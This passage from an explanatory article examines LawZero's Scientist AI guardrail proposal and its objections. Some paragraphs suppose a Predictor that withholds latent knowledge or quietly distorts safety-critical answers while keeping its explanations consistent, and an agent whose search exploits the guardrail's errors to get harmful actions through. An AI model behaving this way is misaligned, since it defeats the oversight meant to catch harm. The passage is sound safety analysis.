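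Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior behind the guardrail is safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover the imperfect Predictors that people would use in practice.

The theorem also covers only danger that arises within the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on the Predictor as outside its scope. The theorem defines risk according to the posterior, so even a perfect Predictor could approve a poisonous chemical if the data contain no sign that it is poisonous. The press release also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but a bound with two unknown factors cannot support a claim that strong.

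### Objections and replies

The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualisation but leaves the algorithm to later work. The line between facts and claims is also unsettled. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while the paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims. The paper's general answer is to label anything doubtful as a claim, because labelling a fact as a claim loses some evidence, while labelling a falsehood as a fact adds it to the data as truth. When a listener asked Bengio about attackers who plant false data, he gave much the same reply and added that developers would have to secure the process that collects the pages. An attack on the labelling program itself would remain a threat.

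*Exact posteriors are intractable.* The paper acknowledges this and claims accuracy only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. In practice, the proposal relies on the Explainer, wide safety margins and refusals to answer, which help only if the Predictor can detect when its approximation is poor. Experience with causal graphs gives reason for caution. The GFlowNets described earlier approximated exact posteriors well with five variables but had trouble with large datasets, and Scientist AI would need a posterior over nearly everything people can express.

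*The Predictor may contain information that its answers don't reveal.* Safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio says he has not solved it. He argues that a well-trained Predictor may leave out such information but will not give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that this is enough for a guardrail that blocks an action whenever the prediction is uncertain. The 2026 paper adds that training would penalise a misleading explanation unless its probabilities were consistent at every step. This check would miss a hidden process that kept its explanations consistent and distorted only the safety-critical answers. The paper relies on the safety bound to make such a process improbable.

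*Factual wording may not generalise.* Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data would be claims, so the Predictor might learn to treat "x is true" as "people would say that x is true" and go back to imitating people. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact about the world can explain many records at once, including measurements, translations and contradictory reports, which makes it the more economical explanation. This is convincing for the shape of the Earth, which has been measured many times, but less so for the motives of a medieval king, because "he wanted war" and "chroniclers believed he wanted war" may predict the same surviving documents.

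When another listener asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named a related problem: the meaning of latent statements might drift during training. He suggested tests that compare what the statements mean with an ordinary language model's understanding of them. The 2026 paper proposes pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for what someone said, and checks that paraphrases and translations get the same answer.

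*A predictor is easy to turn into an agent.* Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled the criticism that someone could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the best one. Bengio agreed, and now intends to build agents in roughly this way. He thinks the main danger is that an agent's search for good actions would exploit the Predictor's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly passed one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 harmful actions at random would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a clever agent would need fewer attempts. Bengio replies that the Predictor can also estimate how reliable its answer is, so the system can reject actions when reliability is low. But the same search might also find actions for which the Predictor overestimates its reliability.

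Someone at the Mila meeting raised the opposite worry, that a system without agency would be less capable, since animals became intelligent by having to act. Bengio answered that engineers need not build intelligence the way evolution did, and that people can add agency on top of the Predictor where they control it. Under the 2026 design, the scaffold may search databases or run simulations for the Predictor, as long as this is done to answer the current question and does not train the Predictor to influence the world.

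### From theory to a working system

In the 2026 paper, the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, presumably because such a model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero would therefore have to train a large network from scratch. The paper suggests that experiments with a retrained language model could still give early evidence about the method's safety and accuracy. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network and the same raw text as today's models, and that it will not take a decade.

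In July 2026, LawZero presented the system as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents and as a tool for generating scientific hypotheses. It described agents built on the Predictor as current research. Bengio hopes to adapt the mathematics of the safety bound to those agents, but the 2026 paper proves the bound only for a single Predictor.
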